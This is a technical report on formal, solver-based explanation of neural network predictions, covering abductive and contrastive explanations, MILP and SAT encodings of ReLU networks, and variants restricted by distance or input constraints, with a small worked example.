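# Rules and Feature Importance from Satisfiability Queries on Neural Networks

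## What the solver is asked and what it returns

A neural network computes its output from an input using a large number of learned weights, and a person cannot tell from the weights alone why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable AI is the field that looks for such reasons. One branch, called logic-based or formal explanation, treats the trained network as a set of mathematical constraints and uses a solver to answer questions about it. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once and, if they can, returns values that satisfy them. The central question is which parts of a particular input guarantee the network's output.

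The answer is a rule. If a bank's network approves a loan application, for example, the rule might be that the applicant's income and repayment record are together enough for approval. This means the network would approve any application with those same two values, however odd the other fields were. The guarantee covers only the network's output, so a rule can be valid even if the network is badly wrong about who repays loans.

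### A network small enough to solve by hand

A classifier is a function κ (kappa) that assigns a class, such as "yes" or "no", to every input. An input is a list of features, for example the fields of a form or the pixels of an image, and each feature has its own range of possible values. All combinations of these values make up the feature space. The instance is the input v = (v1, …, vm) whose prediction κ(v) needs explaining. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) also requires that κ not be constant. If every input got the same class, no feature would affect the prediction.

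The network below has four inputs, x1 to x4, each of which can be any real number from 0 to 1:

score = 2·x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3) − ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) + 0.2·x4 − 2.5

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The class is "yes" if the score is above 0 and "no" otherwise. Together, the two ReLU terms rise with the sum x2 + x3 until it reaches 1, then stay at 1. So x2 and x3 can substitute for each other, because either one at full value gives the whole contribution. The first input has a lot of weight and the fourth has very little.

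The instance is (1, 1, 1, 1). Its score is 2 + 2 − 1 + 0.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, and the prediction is "yes".

### Three kinds of constraint problem

The oldest version of the solver's task is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The solver is given a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and it decides whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. The formula "(a or b) and not a" is satisfiable because it is true when a is false and b is true. Adding "and not b" makes it unsatisfiable. No known algorithm is fast on every SAT problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but solvers routinely handle practical formulas millions of symbols long.

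Plain SAT has only true-or-false variables, so it is poorly suited to networks, which calculate with real numbers. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) allows statements from a mathematical theory, such as linear inequalities, in place of some of those variables. One SMT problem is to find x and y between 0 and 1 such that x + y ≥ 1.5 and either x ≤ 0.2 or y ≤ 0.2. It is unsatisfiable because the sum is at most 1.2 in either case.

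Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) comes from operations research. It describes a problem by linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It is usually used to maximise or minimise a quantity, but it can also be used to check whether any solution exists. A variable that must be 0 or 1 can represent a choice between two cases, which is useful for a ReLU because it is linear in each of its two cases.

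### From a guarantee to a query

Let S be a set of features. S is a sufficient set for the instance v if fixing the features in S at their values in v guarantees the prediction:

∀x ∈ F: (xi = vi for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

Here F is the set of allowed inputs, which for now is the whole feature space. The guarantee is that every input in F that agrees with the instance on S gets the same class as the instance.

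We can't check this formula by trying inputs one at a time, because free features with real values leave infinitely many combinations. But the formula is a statement about all inputs, so it is true exactly when it has no counterexample. A counterexample is an input x that meets three conditions: x agrees with the instance on S, the network computes the class of x, and this class differs from κ(v). Together, these conditions form the query. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used this query to explain neural networks and decided it with SMT and MILP solvers.

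If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", there is no exception, and S is sufficient. This is a proof about every allowed input, which no amount of sampling could supply. If it returns "satisfiable", it also returns an input that meets the demands: a counterexample, which anyone can run through the network to confirm that the class really changes. (A solver can also run out of time. Then nothing follows about S.)

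Both outcomes are easy to reproduce on the small network. The first query fixes x1 and x2 at 1 and requires the class "no", which means a score of 0 or less. Whatever x3 is, the sum x2 + x3 is at least 1, so the two ReLU terms together contribute exactly 1. The score is then 2 + 1 + 0.2·x4 − 2.5, or 0.5 + 0.2·x4. A score of 0 or less would require x4 to be −2.5 or lower, but x4 cannot go below 0. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and {x1, x2} is a sufficient set.

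If the query fixes x1 and x4 instead, setting x2 and x3 to 0 gives a score of 2 + 0 + 0.2 − 2.5 = −0.3, so the query is satisfiable. A solver might return (1, 0, 0, 1) or (1, 0.1, 0.1, 1), whose score is −0.1. Any input that meets the constraints is a valid answer, so there is no reason to expect the one closest to the instance unless the query requires it.

### Abductive explanations

Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement. The set of all features is always sufficient, and adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs for the guarantee to cover. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that is also minimal, meaning that removing any one feature makes it insufficient. The name comes from abduction, reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are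 the instance's feature values.

Four queries are enough to answer the question for the small network. The score never falls when an input rises, so setting the free features to 0 always gives the worst case for "yes".

| Features fixed at 1 | Lowest possible score | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.5 | unsatisfiable |
| x1, x3 | 0.5 | unsatisfiable |
| x1, x4 | −0.3 | satisfiable, e.g. (1, 0, 0, 1) |
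| x2, x3, x4 | −1.3 | satisfiable, e.g. (0, 1, 1, 1) |

Since {x2, x3, x4} fails, every sufficient set must contain x1. Since {x1, x4} fails, every sufficient set must also contain x2 or x3. The smallest sets that meet both conditions are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Both are sufficient, so they are the only abductive explanations. They give the rules "if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then yes" and "if x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, then yes". Each rule is derived from one instance but holds for every allowed input that matches it. Neither rule covers an input with x1 = 0.99, which is a limitation when features take continuous values.

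The fourth input, x4, is in neither explanation, although it affects the score. It could be in one only if adding it made some insufficient set sufficient. Without x4, the lowest possible scores are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, depending on which other inputs are fixed, and x4's contribution of 0.2 is too small to raise any of the negative scores above zero. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of the instance, so x1, x2 and x3 are relevant here and x4 is not.

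Abductive explanations of the same prediction are all minimal, but they can differ in length. The smallest explanation is an abductive explanation with the fewest features. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a classifier that admits students to a university when their estimated probability of admission is at least 0.5. It uses four features: work experience, whether the applicant is applying for the first time, the entrance exam and the grade average. For a student with all four in their favour, there are three abductive explanations: work experience and grades; work experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and grades.

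The second of these has three features, none of which can be removed. With those three fixed and bad grades, the probability is 0.5642, just enough. If the exam result is also free, the probability can drop to 0.2552. Only the pair of work experience and grades is a smallest explanation. In the four-input network, both explanations have two features, so both are smallest.

### Contrastive explanations

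People often want to know why they did not get some other result. For that question the useful set is one that can change the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features Y that satisfies

∃x ∈ F: (xi = vi for every i not in Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

so that some allowed input differs from the instance only within Y and gets a different class. The solver's query is the one from before, with everything outside Y fixed. Only the desired answer is different: "satisfiable" now means success, and the satisfying input shows one change that works.

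In the small network, if x1 is free and the other inputs stay at 1, the score is 2·x1 − 1.3, which is 0 or less when x1 is at most 0.65. So {x1} is a contrastive explanation. Freeing only x2 or only x3 doesn't change the score, because the other one, still at 1, provides their whole contribution. If both are free, the class becomes "no" when their sum is 0.3 or less, so {x2, x3} is the other contrastive explanation. Freeing x4 along with just one of them is not enough, because the score cannot go below 0.5.

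The definition guarantees only that some change to the features in Y changes the prediction. For example, lowering x1 to 0.9 gives a score of 0.5, which is still a "yes". With more than two classes, the definition also accepts a change to any other class, which may not be the one the person hoped for. A contrastive explanation gives a set of features but no new values for them. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, warns that it may differ from a counterfactual explanation, though some papers use the two terms interchangeably.

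Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) introduced this definition in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They proved that the abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so each kind of explanation determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss at least one set.

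If a set S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y, then changing the features in Y can change the prediction while all of S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, then changing features outside S can change the prediction, so those features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S. The sufficient sets are therefore those that contain a feature from every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. In the example, a set that contains a feature from both {x1} and {x2, x3} must contain x1 and either x2 or x3, so the minimal sets are again {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}.

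This theorem adapts a result from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. The solver treats "the network outputs a class other than yes" as a fixed requirement and may drop any of the four equations x1 = 1 to x4 = 1. Together, the requirement and the equations are contradictory. An abductive explanation, which solver researchers call a minimal unsatisfiable subset, is a minimal group of equations that still contradicts the fixed requirement. A contrastive explanation, or minimal correction subset, is a minimal group of equations whose removal ends the contradiction. The theorem's value is mainly practical, because researchers had worked for years on algorithms for finding and listing both kinds of subset, and explanation methods could use them with small changes.

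### Origins and names

The idea of a minimal sufficient condition is much older than explainable AI. In Boolean logic, an implicant of a function is a combination of variable values that makes the function true whatever the other variables are. It is a prime implicant if no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. The philosopher W. V. Quine defined prime implicants in the twentieth century. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes prime implicants as belonging to the classifier as a whole, and an abductive explanation as a prime implicant that is true of the given input. For a "yes" at (1, 1, 1, 1), the assignment x1 = 1, x2 = 1 is such a prime implicant.

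In 2018, Shih and colleagues introduced prime implicants as explanations for machine-learning classifiers, calling them PI-explanations. They converted Bayesian network classifiers, which predict from probabilities, into decision diagrams, graphs that lead from feature values to a yes or a no. Explanations can be read off such a diagram quickly, but the diagram can become exponentially large. In the 2018 paper on abduction, Ignatiev and colleagues skipped the conversion and queried a solver for each prediction, so their method works for any model that constraints can describe. Their definition of an explanation is equivalent to that of a PI-explanation, which is also called a "sufficient reason" in the literature.

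Both papers explain the prediction that a particular US congressman was a Republican, based on his record of 16 votes. The Bayesian classifier's prediction has 30 abductive explanations, and the two shortest use nine votes each. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained four neural networks on the same data and found explanations of three to five votes. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but short explanations don't show that a classifier is right. Since the two papers define explanations equivalently, the difference must come from the classifiers, and it is safer to conclude that the networks let fewer votes decide the outcome.

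The rules for neural networks were not always short, either. The first experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons and data with 9 to 32 features. Abductive explanations kept about 60% of the features on average, and all of them for some inputs. Marques-Silva (2026) sees no improvement on those results for neural network rules that hold over the whole feature space. In most newer work, the guarantees hold only within some distance of the instance.

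### What the better-known methods compute

Most people who explain a neural network's prediction use tools other than a solver, and most of these give each feature a number. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey calls this feature attribution and distinguishes it from feature selection, which picks out a set of features. Five attribution methods appear later in this report.

- **Gradients:** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel at the instance and rank the pixels by its size.
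- **Integrated Gradients:** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, multiply each feature's difference from a baseline input, such as a black image, by the average gradient on the straight line from the baseline to the instance.
- **Occlusion:** Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, cover one part of an image after another with a grey square and record how the classifier's output changes.
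- **LIME:** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, run altered copies of the instance through the model, give more weight to the closer ones, and fit a linear model with few features to the results.
- **SHAP:** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, measure how much the model's expected output changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features could become known.

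Anchors, a later method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, selects features and comes closest to an abductive explanation. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a part of the instance that makes the class very likely to stay the same when the missing features are drawn from some chosen distribution. For an abductive explanation, that probability is always 1.

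## Writing a neural network as constraints

A network has to be written as constraints before a solver can answer queries about it. Most of this is easy, because most of a network is linear. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, which is a linear equation. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, is also linear. So is batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each sum by amounts that are fixed after training. The activation function that comes next is harder, because ReLU bends at 0 and no single linear equation describes it.

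### One binary variable per ReLU

Ignatiev and colleagues took their encoding from earlier work by Fischetti and Jo. It gives each ReLU three variables of its own. If a is the weighted sum that goes in, then y is the output, s is a slack variable that absorbs the negative part of a, and z is a binary variable that selects one of two cases:

- a = y − s
- z = 1 → y ≤ 0
- z = 0 → s ≤ 0
- y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and z is 0 or 1

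The two lines with arrows are indicator constraints. In each, the inequality on the right applies only if z has the value on the left. Modern MILP solvers accept them directly.

If z = 1, then y is at most 0 and at least 0, so y = 0. The equation becomes a = −s, which is possible only if a is 0 or negative, and ReLU outputs 0 for those values. If z = 0, then s = 0 and y = a. This is possible only if a is 0 or positive, and ReLU leaves those values unchanged. When a is exactly 0, z can be either 0 or 1, but y = 0 in both cases. Every sum a therefore has exactly one possible output, which is ReLU(a).

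Without z, the encoding would be wrong. A sum of 2 could be split as y = 2 and s = 0, but also as y = 5 and s = 3, so the solver might return a "counterexample" that the real network would never produce.

Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns class scores into probabilities. Softmax is not linear, but the encoding can leave it out because the class with the highest score also gets the highest probability. The query then requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one.

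### The small network in full

The small network has two ReLUs, so it needs two copies of the encoding. The last row of the table is the query for {x1, x2}, and the other rows are the same for every query.

| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Inputs | x1, x2, x3 and x4 each between 0 and 1 |
| First ReLU | x2 + x3 = y1 − s1; z1 = 1 → y1 ≤ 0; z1 = 0 → s1 ≤ 0 |
| Second ReLU | x2 + x3 − 1 = y2 − s2; z2 = 1 → y2 ≤ 0; z2 = 0 → s2 ≤ 0 |
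| Variables | y1, s1, y2, s2 ≥ 0; z1 and z2 each 0 or 1 |
| Output | score = 2·x1 + y1 − y2 + 0.2·x4 − 2.5 |
| Query | x1 = 1; x2 = 1; score ≤ 0 |

To show that this has no solution, we can go through the values of z1 and z2.

- **z1 = 1:** Here y1 = 0, so the first equation becomes 1 + x3 = −s1. The left side is at least 1 and the right side is at most 0, so this is impossible whatever z2 is.
- **z1 = 0 and z2 = 1:** Here y1 = 1 + x3 and y2 = 0. The second equation becomes x3 = −s2, which forces x3 to be 0. The score is 0.5 + 0.2·x4.
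- **z1 = 0 and z2 = 0:** Here y1 = 1 + x3 and y2 = x3. The two x3 terms cancel in the output, and the score is again 0.5 + 0.2·x4.

Since x4 cannot be negative, the score is never 0 or less. The query is unsatisfiable, in agreement with the earlier calculation by hand.

When a query is satisfiable, the solver returns values for all the variables, but only the values of x1 to x4 form the counterexample. For instance, the counterexample (1, 0, 0, 1) to {x1, x4} comes with y1 = y2 = 0, s1 = 0 and s2 = 1.

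Once every binary variable has a value, only linear constraints remain, which solvers can handle quickly. But the number of combinations of values doubles with each ReLU, so two ReLUs give four and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good solver can discard many combinations at once, as z1 = 1 ruled out two of the four above. Still, no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, because checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Jia and Rinard (2020) point out in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*.

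### Which solver to use

A MILP solver can handle any network built from linear layers and piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU or max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image. A curved activation such as the sigmoid must be replaced with a piecewise-linear approximation. General SMT solvers can take the same constraints and are convenient if the query also contains a lot of ordinary logic. Ignatiev and colleagues tried four SMT solvers, and even the best was slower overall than the MILP solver CPLEX.

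Dedicated verifiers, such as the well-known Marabou, are solvers built for neural networks. Marabou postpones the case split for each ReLU because many splits may turn out not to matter for the query. Users don't have to write binary variables themselves. In the *Marabou Tutorial*, they load a network from a file, set bounds on its inputs, and add any further ReLU with a single function call. The first version of Marabou supported only ReLU and max. The current version, described in *Marabou 2.0* (2024), supports more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint and can also produce proofs of its results.

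Several such tools now exist. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams that competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The competition uses standard file formats for networks and for the properties to check, which makes switching tools easier.

Finding one rule takes many queries that differ by only a constraint or two, so speed on a single query isn't the only consideration. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues knew of faster dedicated tools but didn't test them, because their method depends on adding and removing constraints without starting again.

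### Networks with binary weights

Plain SAT becomes practical if the network is close to Boolean. In a binarized network, weights and activations are either −1 or 1, apart from a few real-valued constants. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) gave what they believe is the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network. They started with a MILP encoding and removed the real numbers step by step.

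Suppose a unit outputs 1 when x1 + x2 − x3 ≥ 0.4 and −1 otherwise. Each input is −1 or 1, so the sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and a threshold of 0.4 is equivalent to a threshold of 1. The sum reaches 1 exactly when at least two of these three statements are true: x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = −1. Every unit reduces in this way to a cardinality constraint, which requires at least a given number of statements to be true. To express it in plain SAT, Narodytska and colleagues add helper variables that keep a running count, each meaning "at least j of the first i statements are true".

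They tested the encoding on robustness, or whether a small change to an image can change its class. With the smallest changes they allowed, they settled 180 of 200 queries on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the SAT encoding and 130 using the version with integer inequalities.

Jia and Rinard built a SAT solver that handles cardinality constraints directly, without the helper variables. This alone made solving more than 100 times faster. They also changed the training so that the networks had fewer non-zero weights and lower thresholds. They checked robustness between 338 and 2,441 times faster than a leading exact verifier did for ordinary networks of the same architecture. Binarized networks also avoid the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic. These benefits require training a binarized network, since the encoding doesn't apply to an ordinary network already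 in use.

Another option is to convert the whole network into a Boolean circuit from which explanations are easy to read, as Shih and colleagues did for Bayesian classifiers. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) does this for networks whose inputs and activations are 0 or 1, even if the weights are real numbers. It converts each neuron, then joins the results and compiles them into one circuit. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) instead starts from cardinality constraints and turns those into decision diagrams.

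Shi and colleagues trained a network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. It was 98.74% accurate, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes. For one image of a 0, the shortest explanation was a set of three white pixels, which guarantee that the network answers 0 whatever the other pixels are. When they kept those three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, the network still answered 0. The explanation correctly describes the network, and it shows that the network has learned little about digits.

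The compiled circuit also makes it possible to compute properties that a single satisfiability query can't determine, such as the number of inputs assigned to a given class. But the circuit may be too large to build. When Shi and colleagues compiled single neurons with 256 inputs, two digits of precision in the weights were enough for 98.6% accuracy. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

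### Tighter bounds, fewer binary variables

For ordinary ReLU networks, the most promising approach is to remove binary variables before the search begins. If a unit's sum a can never be negative, the constraints reduce to y = a, and if it can never be positive, they reduce to y = 0, so neither case needs the binary variable z.

In the small network, x2 + x3 is never negative, so z1 is unnecessary from the start. The second ReLU's sum ranges from −1 to 1, so z2 is initially needed. But the query for {x1, x2} fixes x2 at 1, which raises the lower end of that range to 0. This makes z2 unnecessary too, so the query contains only linear constraints.

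Bounds also matter for the units that keep their binary variable. Some MILP encodings replace the indicator constraints with ordinary inequalities that contain lower and upper bounds on each sum. Tighter bounds leave the solver fewer impossible combinations to consider. Ignatiev and colleagues chose indicator constraints partly to avoid computing good bounds.

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, recompute the bounds for every query. They give each fixed feature its single value and each free feature its full range, then carry these intervals through the network layer by layer. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the fixed features are sufficient and no solver is needed. Otherwise, they use the intervals to simplify the constraints and then call the MILP solver.

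In the small network, if only x4 is free, the score lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Interval bounds never confirm a false guarantee, so this proves the "yes" at once. If x3 is free as well, y1 lies between 1 and 2 and y2 between 0 and 1. Taking the lowest y1 and the highest y2 gives a score of −0.5, so the result is inconclusive. The true minimum is 0.5, because y1 and y2 both depend on x3 and cannot take those two values together. Interval bounds can therefore miss a guarantee that holds.

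Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, get tighter bounds by cutting a feature's range in half and checking each half separately. If one half contains a counterexample, the other doesn't need to be checked. If neither does, the full range has no counterexample. In the small network, the query for {x1, x4} leaves x2 and x3 free, and halving both ranges gives four parts. The second ReLU is always off when x2 and x3 are both at most 0.5 and always on when both are at least 0.5, but the two mixed parts still need z2. The number of parts doubles with each feature split, so Queiroz and colleagues split only three features, picked at random.

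Both methods change how long it takes to find the explanations, but not the explanations themselves. The table compares each method with the unmodified MILP method on some of the networks tested.

| Method | Data and network | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Digits, 3 layers of 8 neurons | 187 s | 189 s |
| Interval bounds | Digits, 6 layers of 12 neurons | 3,505 s | 376 s |
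| Interval bounds | MNIST, 4 layers of 8 neurons | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |
| Interval bounds | MNIST, 6 layers of 8 neurons | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |
| Slicing, 3 features | Heart-Statlog, 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons | 3,318 s | 1,974 s |
| Slicing, 3 features | Hepatitis, 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons | 463 s | 626 s |

Interval bounds cut the time by up to 89%, but they made things slower on 8 of the 14 networks, mostly small ones that needed little solving. In the queries that still went to the solver, interval bounds removed between 32% and 68% of the binary variables, while bounds computed in advance removed at most 23%. Gomes and colleagues also report that the time spent in the solver on the larger MNIST network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. Intervals can never show that a pixel is needed, so every pixel kept in an explanation requires a solver call. The 0.13 seconds therefore seems too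 low, and the total times are safer to rely on.

The effect of slicing is harder to predict. It slowed down every network with two hidden layers and had mixed results on those with four. The largest gain, 40% on Heart-Statlog, came with less than 5% of the binary variables removed, so removing them can't fully explain the gains. All the networks in both papers have about 100 neurons or fewer.

### Encoding a simpler model instead

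If a network is too large to encode, or its weights are secret, one can encode a simpler model that imitates it. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) uses a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. It samples inputs near the instance, labels them with the network's predictions and trains the forest on them. The forest is simple to convert to SAT, because a tree predicts 1 if the input follows none of the paths that end in a 0, and the majority vote is a cardinality constraint. Standard SAT tools then list the abductive and contrastive explanations. The formulas were small, with at most about 7,000 variables and 20,000 clauses.

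The guarantee covers only the forest, which may disagree with the network. Across eight test problems, the forests reproduced the networks' predictions with an average accuracy of 82% to 99%. In one example, a network predicts from a member of Congress's votes that the member is a Democrat. A forest of three trees yields the rule that voting no on a physician fee freeze and on aid to El Salvador is enough for that prediction. The rule always holds for the forest, because those two votes decide two of its three trees. But the forest imitated the network with only 91.66% accuracy, so the rule might fail for the network on some of the inputs where the two disagree. Anyone who can encode the network can check the rule with one more query. If the network is a black box, the only option is to try more inputs.

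## Choosing the inputs a rule must cover and the output it must preserve

The queries so far have let free features take any value in the feature space and have treated any change of class as a counterexample. Rules can be shorter if they have to cover fewer inputs, and stricter requirements on the output tend to make them longer. Changing either setting can also change which features are relevant, so a rule is hard to interpret without knowing both settings.

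### Inputs near the instance

A rule over the whole feature space has to hold even when every free feature takes its most extreme value. Someone who only cares about inputs similar to the instance can set a radius ε. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, call a set S sufficient within distance ε if

∀x ∈ F: ((xi = vi for every i in S) ∧ ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = κ(v)

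The only new part is the condition on ‖x − v‖ₚ, the distance between x and the instance v, where p sets how distance is measured. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest absolute change in any one feature, so each free feature can move by up to ε independently. With p = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes, so those of the free features can total at most ε.

In the small network, with p = ∞, a free feature can range from 1 − ε to 1, because every feature in the instance is already at its maximum. The worst case for "yes" occurs when all the free features are 1 − ε. The table gives the score in that case for several choices of fixed features.

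| Radius ε | Nothing fixed | x4 fixed | x1 fixed | x1 and x4 fixed | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.70 | the empty set |
| 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.70 | {x1}, {x4} |
| 0.4 | −0.18 | −0.10 | 0.62 | 0.70 | {x1} |
| 0.8 | −1.66 | −1.50 | −0.06 | 0.10 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x1, x4} |
| 1 | −2.50 | −2.30 | −0.50 | −0.30 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} |

At a radius of 0.3, the "yes" holds with nothing fixed, so the explanation is the empty set, which is correct but uninformative. At 0.4, fixing x1 is enough. At 0.8, x2 and x3 can both fall to 0.2, which cuts their contribution to the score from 1 to 0.4. With only x1 fixed, the score then drops to −0.06. Fixing x2 or x3 as well restores the full contribution. Fixing x4 instead also works, because it adds 0.16, which is more than the shortfall. A radius of 1 covers the whole feature space, so only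 the two explanations found earlier remain.

x4 is relevant at a budget of 0.8 but not at 0.4 or 1. It is also relevant in a narrow band around 0.34, where the "yes" is so nearly safe that fixing x4 alone preserves it. Relevance also depends on the distance measure. With p = 1 and a budget of 0.34, the worst case is a change of 0.34 to x1 alone, which leaves the score at 0.02, so nothing needs fixing.

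Sufficient sets behave more simply than relevant features. A set that is sufficient at one radius is sufficient at every smaller radius, because the guarantee covers fewer inputs, although the set may no longer be minimal. The number of abductive explanations can fall as ε grows, although Huang and Marques-Silva state that it never does. In the small network, it falls from three to two between 0.8 and 1. Their proof is about the sets of features that can change the prediction, minimal or not, and no such set is lost as ε grows. Their own example has two features and, at a radius of 0.5, one contrastive explanation, which contains both. At a radius of 1, each feature is a contrastive explanation by itself. By the hitting-set theorem, which still holds within a radius, the number of abductive explanations drops from two to one.

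The radius ε connects explanations to adversarial robustness, a much larger field of research. An adversarial example is an input within ε of the instance that the network assigns to a different class, and the network is ε-robust at the instance if there are none. If the network is robust, the empty set of features is sufficient. Otherwise, every sufficient set must include, for each adversarial example, at least one feature that the example changes. An abductive explanation is therefore a minimal set of features that, when fixed, rules out every adversarial example.

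A tool for checking robustness can also answer explanation queries if it lets the user fix features, reports only real adversarial examples and never misses one. Huang and Marques-Silva used Marabou to explain 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They say earlier methods, whose rules covered the whole feature space, could handle only about 20 ReLUs. Part of this gain comes from solving an easier problem, because their rules covered only inputs within a radius of 0.05 or 0.1, and the larger radius already took longer.

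There is no standard way to pick ε. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) tested several values on one image of a handwritten 0. When each pixel could change by 1% of its range, no pixel had to stay fixed. At 5%, the pixels that had to stay fixed roughly showed the shape of the digit, and at 100%, many more had to stay fixed. The paper suggests showing the results for all values of ε in one colour-coded picture and letting the user choose. Using a single ε also assumes that all the features share a scale, which is true of pixels but not of age and income on a loan form unless they are rescaled.

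A radius limits only the free features. Letting the fixed features vary too requires a rule over ranges of values, which is a separate extension.

### Word substitutions in text

Changing an input by 5% makes sense for a pixel but not for a word. Networks that process text first turn each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. One can set a radius around those numbers, but most points inside it don't correspond to any word.

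Wu and colleagues describe an alternative that La Malfa and colleagues introduced in 2021 and tested on sentiment analysis, which classifies a text as positive or negative. The guarantee covers replacing each free word with any of the k words closest to it in the embedding. Suppose a network rates "a gripping and clever film" as positive, and fixing "gripping" is sufficient for k = 10. The network will then still rate the review as positive if the other four words are all replaced at once, each by one of its 10 closest words. Like a larger ε, a larger k makes the rule cover more inputs, so the rule may need to fix more words.

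La Malfa and colleagues also let each word have its own penalty and looked for the sufficient set with the lowest total penalty. When all the penalties are equal, this is the smallest sufficient set.

Words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", can be close neighbours in an embedding because they occur in similar sentences. If "dull" is one of the ten words nearest to "clever", the rule may have to fix "clever" as well.

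### Only possible or realistic inputs

Both of these restrictions keep the inputs close to the instance. Another criticism of whole-space rules is that they cover inputs that will never occur, which makes them too long. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. Fixing a set of pixels might guarantee the output "0" for every image of either digit and still not be sufficient, because the network outputs "1" for some picture of a cat with the same values at those pixels. The rule then has to fix more pixels to exclude the cat.

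Whole-space rules do have an advantage, which is that nobody has to define what a realistic input is. They hold for a broken sensor or a deliberately strange input as well. But some combinations are plainly impossible, and there is little reason to guard against those. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study rules that ignore them:

∀x ∈ F: (C(x) ∧ (xi = vi for every i in S)) → κ(x) = κ(v)

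Here C(x) means that x satisfies every known constraint, such as "only women can be pregnant". If a solver can express the constraints, they become part of the query. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is valid under the constraints, so adding constraints never makes the smallest explanation longer and can make it shorter. For example, if x2 + x3 were at least 1 in every possible input to the small network, the score with x1 fixed could not fall below 0.5, and {x1} would be sufficient.

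Constraints can also add unwanted explanations. Suppose instead that x4 can never exceed x2. Fixing x4 at 1 then forces x2 to be 1, so {x1, x4} becomes sufficient regardless of the 0.2 that x4 adds to the score. An example from Cooper and Amgoud shows how many explanations a constraint can add. The classifier copies the last of n yes-or-no features and ignores the others, but a constraint ties the last feature to how many of the others are "yes". With 11 features, the last one is "yes" exactly when at least five of the other ten are. If all 11 are "yes", the obvious explanation is the last feature, but any five of the others are also an explanation, which adds 252 more.

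To fix this, Cooper and Amgoud compare rules by coverage, the set of possible inputs that a rule applies to. They discard a rule if another valid rule covers all the same inputs and more. If x4 is always at most x2, the rule for {x1, x4} covers only inputs in which x1, x2 and x4 are all 1. The rule for {x1, x2} covers those and also inputs with a lower x4, so {x1, x4} is discarded. The same test leaves only the obvious explanation in the 11-feature example. But finding explanations that pass this test is much harder than finding ordinary ones. Cooper and Amgoud also offer versions that check only a sample of the possible inputs. These need far less computation, but the explanations of different predictions may no longer be coherent with each other.

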